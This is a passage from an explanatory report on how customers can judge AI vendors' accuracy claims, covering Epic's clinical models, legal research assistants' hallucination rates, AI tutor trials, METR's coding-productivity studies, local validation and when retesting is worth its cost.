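| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 | 5 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 | 3 |
| Missed appointment | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 | 2 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | 0.89 | – | 1 |

Epic's figure was higher in every row, but by only 0.01 for two of the tools. One of these, the deterioration index, has the most independent evidence of any tool in the table. Epic's reporting was therefore more optimistic for some tools than for others, so a customer couldn't have corrected for it by subtracting a fixed amount from each figure.

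Some of the larger gaps partly reflect unusual groups of patients. The lowest result for readmission comes from 467 people receiving antibiotics outside hospital, while three general hospitals near Duke University got between 0.72 and 0.76, in line with Epic's 0.73. Two of the three studies of the end-of-life tool covered only cancer patients, who are harder to rank because most are seriously ill. The third study is a better test of the tool for general use. It covered about 216,000 people aged 65 or over and found 0.82, still well below Epic's 0.89.

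The different definition and timing probably matter more to the sepsis result than the small number of development sites. Nine of the eleven results in the combined figure come from the study of nine hospitals, and even the best of the nine was below Epic's range. If Epic's three hospitals had just happened to differ from the average, some of the nine should have done as well as those three. The combined figure is less precise than it looks, however, because the other two results come from overlapping periods at the same Michigan hospital.

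Independent results also varied so much between sites that an average poorly predicts the result at any one of them. A hospital that sees 0.79 reported for the deterioration index might get 0.72 or 0.85, as two hospitals in the same network did.

### What a correct AUROC tells a hospital

Epic's AUROC for the second sepsis model was about right, and it was useful for one decision, whether to replace the first version. A hospital still using the first version could conclude from the higher AUROC that the second was probably better at ranking patients, and the comparison at all four health systems confirmed this.

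The AUROC was a poor guide to how the model would perform on the wards. MetroHealth had a higher AUROC than OHSU, 0.92 against 0.85, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct because sepsis was less than a third as common among its patients. Emory had a higher AUROC than Michigan, but its staff got about two hours' warning, compared with seven at Michigan. Nor can a hospital use an AUROC range of 0.83 to 0.86 to plan how many patients its staff will have to examine. For every 1,000 patients, staff at Michigan would have had to examine about 190 to find 25 with sepsis, and staff at MetroHealth about 55 to find 11.

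Epic had some of the more useful figures. According to Dutta and colleagues, Epic's own tests found that, at a sensitivity of 60%, between 14% and 20% of flagged patients had sepsis, close to what the four health systems later found. A customer who read this range would have expected at least four false alarms for every correct one. Epic could also have reported how much warning the model gave and how many sepsis patients had no usable score, from the same scores and patient records it used to calculate the AUROC.

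## Independent tests of other deployed tools and their own faults

A law firm can't check an AI research assistant as easily as a hospital can check a sepsis warning, because nobody records the right answer to every question its lawyers ask. Firms have relied instead on vendors' claims and outsiders' findings. In 2023 and 2024, after courts reprimanded lawyers for citing cases that ChatGPT invented, the two companies that dominate US legal research promised that their assistants would avoid the problem. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A Thomson Reuters executive said that having the assistant find relevant documents before answering cut hallucinations (made-up content) "to nearly zero".

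### Legal research tools that promised not to invent citations

Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested these promises with 202 questions in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025). The team, based mostly at Stanford University, registered the questions in advance so that it couldn't pick ones the tools were known to fail. Eighty were general research questions, including some from practice bar exams, and 70 had answers that depended on the place or date. Another 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The last 22 rested on a false premise. For example, one asked for a case establishing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would have fallen on solar panels.

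The researchers graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. For example, an answer that correctly states that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage but cites a case about police questioning counts as a hallucination. They labeled refusals and answers without sources for their main claims "incomplete". Another grader marked 48 of the answers without seeing the first grades and agreed on 85% of them (a kappa of 0.77).

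| Tool | Tested in 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI (LexisNexis) | 22 March–22 April | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 22 March–22 April | About 20% | 62% | About 18% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 23–27 May | 42% | 25% | 33% |

OpenAI's GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). The legal tools did better, but the comparison put GPT-4 at a disadvantage because it had no documents to search and was told not to hedge unless absolutely necessary.

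LexisNexis's promise could be narrowly true despite the 17%, because a link can lead to a real case that doesn't support the answer. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it linked to a real case that another judge had decided. A lawyer may take longer to spot this error than an invented case, which a quick search would expose.

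### The vendors' objections

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, covered only one Thomson Reuters product, Ask Practical Law AI, which searches a library of guides, templates and checklists. Thomson Reuters' *AI on Trial* objects that the company never intended this tool for research into cases and statutes, and designed it to decline questions outside its library. That would explain most of the incomplete answers. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, replied in LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) that the team had asked three times, without success, for access to the comparable product, AI-Assisted Research.

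The objection was fair, but testing the right product didn't vindicate the company. After Thomson Reuters provided access, the researchers found that AI-Assisted Research was accurate about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI but also hallucinated nearly twice as often. Its answers averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more room for mistakes. If every word carried the same risk, answers as long as AI-Assisted Research's would raise Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate from 17% to about 26%, closing roughly half the gap between the two.

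Thomson Reuters also had a figure of its own. In Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024), the company puts the accuracy of AI-Assisted Research at about 90%. It had used hundreds of real-world research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a third, more senior lawyer settled disagreements. In Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters* (2024), an interview published four days later, the company explained that it tested only the types of question its customers ask, and that it considered how helpful an answer was and how much harm an error might do. The two tests therefore differed in both questions and grading:

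| Share of answers judged accurate | Stanford's questions | Customers' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford's grading rules | 42% | Unknown |
| Thomson Reuters' grading rules | Unknown | About 90% |

Without the two missing figures, a law firm can't tell how much of the gap comes from harder questions and how much from stricter grading. Even if Thomson Reuters' graders had accepted every incomplete answer, the score on Stanford's questions would have been only 67%. Trick questions don't explain the rest of the gap, because accuracy was highest on questions with a false premise and lower on those closest to lawyers' real work. Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that they made the questions challenging and their rates aren't estimates for ordinary use.

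LexisNexis objected to the study's broad definition of hallucination and pointed out that it had upgraded Lexis+ AI in late April 2024, after the tests. It still used the study in its marketing. LexisNexis' *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* (2024), dated 1 June, advertises that Lexis+ AI answered accurately more than three times as often as the Thomson Reuters product, meaning Ask Practical Law AI. Lexis+ AI answered accurately about one and a half times as often as AI-Assisted Research, which the researchers added to the study two days later.

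All these figures are now old. Most of the tests were run in spring 2024, a year before the study reached a journal, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading it with caution because the products have changed. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters now tests a newer product, CoCounsel Legal, on its own benchmark, with experienced attorneys reviewing the product's work on 50 complex tasks. *Yesterday Came OpenAI's Launch Into Legal* (Ambrogi, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a GPT-6 model for legal work in September 2026, along with 26 plugins from legal technology vendors. The 2024 error rates are weak evidence about any of these products.

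### A comparison that the largest vendors avoided

Vals AI, a US business that evaluates AI systems, published *VLAIR*, its latest comparison of legal research tools, in October 2025. *VLAIR* compared answers from Alexi, Counsel Stack, Midpage and ChatGPT with lawyers' answers to 200 US legal research questions. All four products beat the lawyers overall and scored within four points of one another, according to Briefly's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*. With 200 questions, a four-point gap could easily be due to chance. The lawyers did better on four of the ten types of question, by an average of nine points, according to Legal Cheek's *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* (2025).

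Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part. A third large vendor, vLex, entered its assistant but withdrew it before publication, telling Legaltech Monitor (2025) that the benchmark wasn't designed for enterprise tools. This may be the real reason, since Vals AI asked each question without follow-ups or the features lawyers would use in practice. But a vendor that had seen a poor score could give the same explanation. LexisNexis had also withdrawn Lexis+ AI from every task covered in Vals AI's first legal report (February 2025).

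It isn't clear who paid for the October study. Customers would want to know, because the companies that an AI evaluation business ranks may also be its clients. Vals AI's newest legal work, reported in November 2026, was a joint project with NextLadder Ventures. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) reports that the project tested 23 models, not vendors' research tools. The models met only 30% to 50% of the criteria for directing people to local legal services.

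### Vendors that publish nothing

Veterinarians usually have no figures on how well their AI tools work, whereas lawyers have conflicting ones. *A systematic audit of transparency and validation disclosure* (Brundage, 2026) examined the public documents for 71 AI products on sale to North American veterinarians in November 2025. Nineteen analyse X-rays and other scans, and 47 work with text, for example by writing up notes or suggesting diagnoses. Vendors don't need federal approval to sell such tools, and no federal rule requires them to publish how well the tools work.

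Brundage scored each product on 25 yes-or-no items, including accuracy figures, the source of the training data and known failures. Phrases like "world-class accuracy" earned no credit, and neither did a percentage in an advertisement unless the vendor added something like a sample size or a citation. The average score was 6.4%, or fewer than two of the 25 items, and vendors had disclosed none of the items for 45 of the 71 products.

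Seven of the 19 scanning tools had published accuracy figures or peer-reviewed evidence, compared with one of the 47 text tools. Even then, a vendor may cite a good study of one condition while selling a platform marketed as detecting dozens. Only one of the 71 vendors described the species, breed, age and sex of the animals in its training data, so a veterinarian usually can't tell whether a tool was trained on animals like the patient.

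Brundage did all the audit's scoring and checked it by rescoring 14 products a week later, which shows that the scoring was consistent but not that another scorer would agree. No independent panel of experts has validated the index. The paper reports a top score of 55.6%, which isn't possible with 25 yes-or-no items unless some didn't apply to that product. Vendors may also show customers evidence in private, so a low score doesn't prove that a tool is inaccurate. Still, a second scorer would probably find little evidence in the public documents for the 45 products that scored zero.

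### How "conflicting" became "wrong"

In September 2026 Product.ai, a startup that checks claims about products, published a study of AI shopping advice. The company asked the free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity 220 questions, five times each, and collected 8,794 answers. The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026) reports that 86% of the questions produced a "repeatable factual conflict". Cawley's *Study* (2026), on Tech.co, turned this into a headline that the assistants "Are Wrong 86% of the Time".

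The 86% is a share of questions, and each question had about 40 answers. A conflict could also mean that two services disagreed about a specification, in which case one of them may have been right. Suppose each of the eight versions consistently got some detail wrong on 22% of the questions, independently of the others. The share of questions with at least one such error would be

$$1-(1-0.22)^8\approx 86\%$$

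The free and paid versions of a service probably share many errors, so the real error rate could be well above 22% without coming close to 86%. Product.ai reported "costly error" rates ranging from 14% for paid Perplexity to 56% for free Gemini. Of the 913 price answers it could check, 85% were right, and the wrong ones were off by a median of $300. Errors that large matter to someone buying a laptop, but the headline greatly overstated the failures the study found.

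Reports of a study by Searchable, which sells a service to companies concerned about how AI describes them, also used different measures of error. Engage Web's *Research finds AI chatbots providing incorrect info on UK retailers* reports at least one false statement about 64% of businesses, while Retail Focus gives the share of inaccurate answers as 4% to 10%, depending on the service. If 5% of answers are wrong, 20 answers about a business have a 64% chance of including at least one error. A tester can therefore push the share of businesses with an error towards 100% by asking more questions about each one.

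A failure rate can also be high because it combines several faults. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a Forum AI study in which 90% of chatbots' answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained a factual error.

Product.ai and Searchable both gain if people distrust AI answers, just as a vendor gains if people trust those answers. Even if all their figures are accurate, the two companies have a reason to lead with the most alarming ones, so a reader should look for the others too. Academic researchers can have commercial ties too. Magesh and colleagues declare no conflicts of interest, but disclose that one of them advises companies that work with language models.

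### Which tools get tested, and which results get noticed

Auditors tend to test tools they already suspect. Magesh and colleagues reasonably designed their questions partly in response to vendors' bold promises, but tools with modest advertising may never get the same attention. Journalists then have more reason to report a failure than a success.

Suppose 20 of 100 tools are bad. Auditors test 15 of the bad tools and 10 of the 80 good ones, so 60% of the tools they test are bad. If the press covers 12 of the 15 failures and 3 of the 10 successes, 80% of the tools readers hear about are bad. Even if every test were accurate, readers would greatly overestimate how many tools fail. They may also overestimate how often Epic's tools fail, because its first sepsis model became far better known than the tools for which Epic's figures held up.

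Vendors create the opposite bias when they can choose whether to take part. If ten tools would get evenly spaced scores from 60% to 87%, their average would be 73.5%. If the five weakest withdraw, the published average is 81%. A customer who wants to know how a whole market performs therefore needs a test that covers every product or a random sample, and an organiser who publishes all the results.

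### What outsiders can't see

Even a careful outsider usually lacks the vendor's record of what customers ask. Magesh and colleagues point out that only the vendors know the real mix of legal questions, so outsiders have to guess at it, and the vendor can always reply that they guessed wrong. A vendor that makes this objection should publish the mix, which it could do without revealing any client's question.

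Independent testers may also not know how a tool is set up. When the fact-checking organisation Full Fact tested chatbots, OpenAI objected that it had used the developer interface, which doesn't give the usual ChatGPT experience. Google objected that the models tested were out of date. These objections are reasonable if the ordinary product has a web search or newer model that the tested version lacked. In the legal study, the tools' answers changed during testing, particularly those of Lexis+ AI, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the vendor had changed its software or the underlying model.

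Outsiders also have to send their questions to the vendor to test the tool. The vendor could then correct the answers to those questions without improving the tool in general. Magesh and colleagues guarded against this by publishing only half of their questions and keeping the rest for future tests.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

To compare a vendor's figure with an outsider's, or one tool with another, a customer should check that both tests match in these respects:

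- **Product:** the version, its settings, the documents it can search and whether users can ask follow-up questions
- **Questions:** the same ones, or random samples of the same customers' work from the same period
- **Grading:** the same definition of an error, the same treatment of refusals and partial answers, and graders who don't know which tool wrote what
- **Counting:** the same unit, whether that is a claim, an answer, a question or a business
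- **Publication:** an agreement, made before anyone sees the results, that all of them will appear

Few existing tests match on all five, but the two sides can still change one thing at a time. Thomson Reuters could apply its own grading rules to the answers the Stanford team has published. If AI-Assisted Research then scored 80% instead of about 42%, most of the dispute would be about what counts as a good answer, and a law firm could read a few dozen answers and decide which rules suit its work.

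## Tests by the customer, trials of outcomes and retesting after updates

A law firm that has found grading rules it trusts still has to find out whether a research assistant will work as well in its own office as it did in someone else's test. The vendor's claim assumes that the customer will run the same system in similar conditions, but a lot can differ:

| What differs | Example |
|---|---|
| Data format | The vendor tested typed text, but the customer has scanned forms |
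| Prompt | The customer asks for answers under 50 words, and the assistant starts leaving out deadlines |
| Documents searched | The customer's library mixes lapsed policies with current ones |
| Tools | The customer doesn't let the agent look up payments, so it guesses |
| Threshold | A sepsis score that triggers an alert at one hospital doesn't trigger one at another |
| Staff habits | Staff check every answer during the test but later approve them unread |
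| Model version | The vendor tested one version and now supplies the next |

Missing data alone can make a model much less accurate. In *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave a small language model the records of 181 liver cancer patients at one hospital and asked for a diagnosis. The model was right 92% of the time with complete records, 86% when the researchers removed the radiologists' conclusions but kept their descriptions of the images, and 79% without any imaging reports. A hospital that keeps its imaging reports in a system the tool can't read might get much worse results than the vendor did in its test.

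### Local validation step by step

A customer can look for such problems through local validation, which means testing the tool on its own data and in its own setting. For the insurance assistant, it might work like this:

1. The insurer writes down what the assistant will do, which version and settings it will test, what share of answers must be right, and what will happen if the assistant falls short.
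2. It draws several hundred questions at random from recent calls and emails. Experienced claims handlers decide what a correct answer to each one must contain.
3. The assistant answers the questions, and the handlers grade the answers. The insurer compares the result with the pass mark, allowing for the size of the sample.
4. The insurer runs its own shadow test for a few weeks, while staff answer policyholders as usual.
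5. A few clerks use the assistant in a pilot, and a handler checks each answer before it goes out.
6. The insurer adopts the assistant, limits it to the questions it handles well, or turns it down.

The customer has to set the pass mark before seeing the results, because a manager who has already seen a score of 91% can easily decide that 90% is good enough. Qiu and colleagues describe a statistical version of this problem. When they used a hospital's sample to find the cut-off that would let the tool handle the most cases, the tool met the pass mark on new cases much less often.

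### Certifying a clinical agent on local cases

Qiu and colleagues, from West China Hospital and the medical device maker Mindray, tested a way for hospitals to make the decision in step 3. Their agent runs on a hospital's own computer. It questions a patient, orders tests and submits a diagnosis. The same model then scores whether the evidence is sufficient for a diagnosis, without seeing the diagnosis it proposed. The hospital accepts the agent's diagnosis in the half of cases with the highest scores and sends the rest to clinicians.

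The team required at least 95% of the accepted diagnoses to be correct. To allow for luck, it applied this pass mark to the lowest success rate that the results leave plausible. This is the Wilson lower bound:

$$L=\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}-z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of accepted diagnoses that are correct, $n$ is the number accepted, and $z$ is 1.645 for 95% confidence. If 144 of 150 diagnoses are correct, $\hat p$ is 96%, but $L$ is about 92%, so the agent fails.

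The researchers simulated the decision on four sets of past cases. They split each set at random 200 times, each time using one part as the hospital's local sample and checking the decision on the rest.

| Cases | Correct, all cases | Correct, accepted half | Size of local sample | Splits in which the agent passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common emergencies (551) | 84% | 98.9% | 300 | 98% |
| Acute abdominal pain (599) | 81% | 96.7% | 300 | 17.5% |
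| Mixed specialties (274) | 48% | 55.5% | 150 | 0% |
| Liver cancer (181) | 92% | 98.9% | 120 | 28% |

For the mixed specialties, the agent failed every time, even when the researchers lowered the pass mark to 90%. When it failed on abdominal pain, it usually passed once they ran it five times on each case and took the consensus, which required about five times as much computing. If it had still failed, all cases would have gone to clinicians. In at most 3.5% of splits in any of the four sets, the procedure approved an agent that then missed the pass mark on the remaining cases.

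The agent did equally well on the accepted emergencies and liver cases, but it passed far less often on the liver cases because the local sample was smaller. With 60 accepted cases, half of the 120, the lower bound is 95.7% if every diagnosis is correct and 92.9% if one is wrong. With 150 accepted cases, the agent can make three errors and still pass. A hospital with few cases will therefore often reject a good tool.

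The liver result is also less impressive than it looks, because a simple rule that searched the imaging reports for cancer terms was just as accurate over all 181 cases. The simulations used past records, so they don't show what would happen to patients. Qiu and colleagues warn that a hospital can't copy another's cut-offs, prompt wording or model settings without recalibrating on its own cases, and that it must keep monitoring errors after launch.

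### Customers with few cases

Many customers can't collect several hundred cases or pay experts to grade them. At five minutes an answer, a claims handler needs 25 hours to grade 300 answers. A large insurer can easily spare that time, but a firm with two handlers would struggle to.

Small customers could share the work. A trade association might collect 30 questions from each of ten insurers and test the assistant on all 300. If results on questions from the same insurer had a correlation of 0.1, the 300 would give about as much precision as 77 independent questions. The assistant could also work badly for one insurer even if its average score were good.

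Each insurer could reduce that risk by looking at its own 30 results and stopping if it finds four or more errors. This rule would have a 99% chance of catching an assistant that gets 30% of its questions wrong, and only a 6% chance of rejecting one that gets 5% wrong. But an assistant with a 15% error rate would still pass about a third of the time, so a small local test can reveal that a tool is badly suited to a customer without being able to show that it meets a high standard.

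Larger customers could also publish their local results and the settings they used. A small customer without such results to rely on can have staff check every answer at first and record their corrections. If the staff actually check the answers, the customer will have a graded sample after a few months.

### Why an accurate tool may not help

Even if the assistant passes local validation, policyholders may not be better off, because they may misunderstand a correct answer or fail to act on it. Time saved at one step can also be lost at the next. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used differences in when 718 firms adopted AI coding tools to study the tools' effects. The tools made coding more productive, but those gains did not fully carry through to software output. With AI agents, code review became a bottleneck, as reviews took longer and more changes needed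 revision. A firm that measured only how fast its programmers wrote code would have overestimated the benefit.

A pilot can also mislead if it compares people who chose to use a tool with people who didn't. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes an Arizona study of Goblins, an AI mathematics tutor. Pupils who used it to solve at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar pupils who used it less or not at all, but the regular users may have been more motivated.

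Random assignment deals with this problem, because motivated people are equally likely to be in either group. When policyholders report a loss, the insurer could randomly assign them to the assistant or the usual service, and compare how many in each group file a claim on time. If 80% file on time with the usual service, the insurer would need about 900 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 85%. Small customers will seldom have that many, so they may have to rely on trials run elsewhere.

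### Three trials of AI tutors

Schools and universities have tested AI tutors in this way, and three trials reported in 2026 reached very different results. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) tested Google's tutor in Sierra Leone. Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* (2026) tested Khan Academy, an online practice platform, with its AI tutor Khanmigo in Tennessee. Liu, Sweet and colleagues' *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* tested a study assistant at the University of Maryland.

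| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the trial | Google and Fab AI, with tests set by an outside firm | Researchers at the University of Toronto and a consultancy | The university, which developed the tool |
| Who took part | 1,763 pupils in 12 schools | Pupils in remedial mathematics at 18 schools | 2,379 students of 30 instructors |
| Unit assigned at random | Classroom | Grade within a school | Instructor |
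| Length | Eight weeks | Two school years | One semester |
| Comparison | Usual lessons | Usual remedial sessions, often with other software | Same or similar courses without the tool |
| Use | 69% of pupils reached 12 hours | The median pupil messaged the tutor on a third of practice days | About 15% of students ever used it |
| Effect, in standard deviations (SD) | +0.26 | +0.06 to +0.08 a year | −0.37 in sections of the same course |

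The effect in Sierra Leone would move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The confidence interval was wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. Google had an interest in a good result, but it registered the analysis in advance, and the outside firm scored the tests without knowing which pupils had used Gemini. Teachers planned the lessons, put pupils in pairs and led a discussion afterwards, so the trial measured the effect of Gemini together with those lessons. A school that only hands out the app shouldn't expect the same gain. Pupils who were already good at mathematics gained more, which matters if a school wants to help those who are behind.

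In Tennessee, the gains were similar to those from Khan Academy without AI, so Oreopoulos and Low think the gains probably came from structured practice. Pupils messaged the tutor in only 17% of the sessions in which they made a mistake, and most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. The trial can't isolate the tutor's effect because the groups also did different exercises. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* comes closer to isolating the effect of AI help, using an experiment in which more than 6,000 pupils in the same district were randomly assigned mathematics software with or without it. Pupils with AI help worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but were more accurate on those they reached.

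Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, points out in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* that the company didn't design or run the Tennessee trial. He emphasises a gain of 0.14, the estimated effect of a full year of active participation. The lower range of 0.06 to 0.08 covers everyone assigned to the programme, including pupils who improved enough to leave the remedial sessions. Both figures are legitimate, but a school district needs the lower one to estimate the programme's effect on all the pupils it enrols. Even that gain may be good value at about $15 per pupil a year.

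Maryland's provost asked for the trial before offering the tool to all 40,000 students, according to Barshay. The fall in grades is hard to attribute to the tool. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only 15% of students used it and that about 40% of those had only one session. If the whole loss of 0.37 standard deviations had fallen on those students, each would have lost about 2.5 standard deviations, enough to put an average student in the bottom 1% of the class.

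The tool could have affected other students if instructors changed how they taught, but the two groups of instructors may also have differed by chance. With only 30 instructors, a few strict graders could have affected the result. The estimate across all courses, −0.29, was less certain (P < 0.10). After the trial, the provost had good reason not to expect higher grades from simply turning the tool on, but the trial is weak evidence that using the tool harms learning.

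The tool was also rarely set up as a tutor, as only two instructors ended the term with the optional mode that guides students towards an answer switched on. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports a gain of 0.32 standard deviations (95% interval 0.06 to 0.59), measured mostly in supervised exams, when instructors designed the AI tools for their own classes. The tools and universities were different, so design may not explain the whole contrast with Maryland. But the contrast and the trial in Sierra Leone together suggest that a customer should test the tool along with the training and routines it plans to use.

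### A trial of coding assistants and its follow-up

Pilots often end with a survey of how much time staff think the tool saved them. A trial that METR (2025) ran from February to June 2025 gives good reason to distrust the answers. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly selected the tasks on which they could use AI. They took about 20% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. METR considered the slowdown less robust than another finding, that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up.

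The estimates from a second trial, which began in August 2025, no longer show a slowdown. METR (2026) estimated that returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) consider these figures unreliable and think they probably underestimate the time saved. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and those who gain most from AI may be the most likely to refuse. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't measure time reliably when someone ran several agents at once.

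A customer could face the same difficulty, because few staff will agree to work without a tool once they depend on it. A randomised pilot is easier to run before the tool becomes routine.

### When a test result expires

Test results become weaker evidence as the tool, the work or the people change. Vendors can change the model behind a product without renaming the product, and a customer that isn't told may not realise that its results describe an older version. Google updated Gemini during the trial in Sierra Leone, so students used Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first six weeks and Gemini 3.0 Pro for the last three. Google and Fab AI accepted this because ordinary classrooms also get the latest version. That makes sense for testing a way of teaching with Gemini, but the result doesn't show how well either version works alone.

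Some vendors let customers pin a version, so that their requests keep going to that version until they choose to switch. This gives customers time to test the next one. But vendors eventually retire old versions, and a pinned version may lack useful fixes. Even with the model pinned, the documents it searches, the vendor's safety filters and the questions people ask can still change.

Even a better model can need a new test, because a customer may have tuned its settings to the previous model. When Qiu and colleagues replaced the small model that scored the evidence with a larger one, the scores bunched towards the middle of the scale. A hospital that kept its old cut-off could then have sent the wrong cases to clinicians.

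Results can also change while the model stays the same. The liver cancer study included two types of cancer. After the researchers added cases that raised the share of the rarer type from 14% to 37%, the agent's accuracy on accepted cases fell from 98.9% to 88.3%. A wet winter could have a similar effect for the insurer by bringing in more questions about floods.

The insurer can watch for drift by grading a random sample of answers every month, but a small sample will often miss it. Suppose the error rate doubles from 4% to 8%. If the insurer grades 50 answers a month and investigates when it finds five or more errors, it has a 37% chance of noticing in any one month. If it grades 200 and investigates at 14 errors, the chance is 74%. In both cases, it would investigate unnecessarily in no more than 5% of months when the error rate is still 4%. Counting how often staff correct the assistant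 takes less work, but the count may fall simply because they have stopped checking.

### Which changes call for a retest

Not every change justifies repeating the whole local validation. On 29 January 2026, Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically instead of waiting for a click, and Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils messaged it. A customer might match the test to the change like this:

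| Change | Retest |
|---|---|
| New layout or button | A quick check that the tool works and people still use it as before |
| Edited prompt or new documents to search | Stored cases on the affected subjects, plus a random sample of the others |
| New model version | All stored cases on both versions, new thresholds if needed, and a short silent run |
| Change in the mix of work, or more errors in the monthly sample | A fresh random sample of current cases |
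| New use, or removal of human checks | Full local validation, including a pilot |
| Serious error | A search for the cause, then tests on similar cases and a pause in the affected use |

Stored cases go out of date, so the insurer should replace some each year and correct reference answers when policies change.

A customer can test whether an update helps staff work faster by randomly giving some of them the old version and others the new one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this design, in which participants had eight hours to make a program run faster using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the others' eight-hour results. Nobody had to work without AI, which avoided the problem that spoiled the earlier trial. The design can't show whether either model is better than none,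 but a customer that already uses the old version mainly needs to know whether to switch.

A customer can plan these retests only if it knows what has changed. It can ask for a contract that requires notice of new model versions and changes to prompts, filters or search. It can also put the same 50 questions to the assistant every week. Answers will vary a little from run to run, but if the assistant suddenly fails ten it used to get right, the insurer should ask the vendor what changed and have staff check the assistant's answers until the insurer finds out.

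## How much evidence is adequate, and who decides

A customer can always run another test, but each one costs money and delays the benefits of a good tool. How much evidence is enough depends on what is at stake, the subject of the last of the five premises behind a vendor's claim.

### When another test is worth its cost

Another test is worthwhile if the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost in money and delay:

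$$q\,d\,L > C+(1-q)\,B$$

Here $q$ is the chance that the tool is unfit for the job, $d$ is the chance that the test would reveal this, and $L$ is the loss from using an unfit tool until someone notices. $C$ is the cost of the test, and $B$ is the benefit a good tool would have brought during the delay. This simple version leaves out the loss from wrongly rejecting a good tool.

Suppose an insurer is considering an assistant that drafts letters, which clerks read before sending. A good assistant would save $4,000 a week. A hospital is considering a triage tool that decides which emergency patients doctors see first. A good tool would bring benefits worth $20,000 a week, but an unfit one would dangerously delay treatment for two patients a week, a harm the hospital values at $100,000 per patient.

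| | Drafting assistant | Triage tool |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the tool is unfit | 20% | 5% |
| Weekly loss if it is unfit | $2,000 | $200,000 |
| Time before anyone notices | 3 weeks | 52 weeks |
| Proposed test | 300 letters, two weeks | Shadow test, six weeks |
| Chance that the test reveals an unfit tool | 90% | 90% |
| Loss the test can be expected to prevent | $1,080 | $468,000 |
| Cost of the test | $1,500 | $100,000 |
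| Expected cost of delay | $6,400 | $114,000 |

The hospital should run its test and the insurer should not, though a one-day check of 30 letters would be just worthwhile for the insurer instead. The check would cost about $790, including the delay, and would prevent an expected loss of $900 if it had a 75% chance of revealing an unfit assistant.

If the triage tool passes, the chance that it is unfit falls from 5% to about 0.5%. A second test of the same kind would then cost the hospital about $219,000 and prevent an expected loss of only $49,000, so it would not be worth running. Even the $49,000 is probably an overestimate, because the second test would tend to miss whatever the first one missed.

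The rule's weakness is that someone has to guess $q$ before running the test that would help estimate it. A rough guess is often enough. The hospital's test is worthwhile if the chance that the tool is unfit is above about 2.3%. The insurer's two-week test would be worthwhile only above 71%, and an insurer that pessimistic wouldn't buy the assistant. The value of a delayed treatment is harder to settle, because people disagree about it for moral reasons.

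The answer also depends on who bears the loss. If the triage tool's vendor paid for the test and the delay but bore only a tenth of the harm, the test would cost it $214,000 and save it $46,800. A vendor that cared only about money would skip a test that is clearly worthwhile for patients and the hospital together.

Sharing a test among customers has limited benefit because each customer still bears the full cost of its own delay. If 100 hospitals planned to buy the triage tool, one test for all of them would cost $11.5 million, nearly all of it from delay, and prevent an expected loss of $46.8 million. For 100 insurers waiting to use the drafting assistant, the two-week test would still cost far more than it saved.

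### Accuracy claims in US law

Under US law, advertisers must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they make it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) applied this principle to Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In April 2025, the director of the FTC's consumer protection bureau said the tool "did no better than a coin toss". Independent testing found that it was 53% accurate on general-purpose content, according to the National Law Review.

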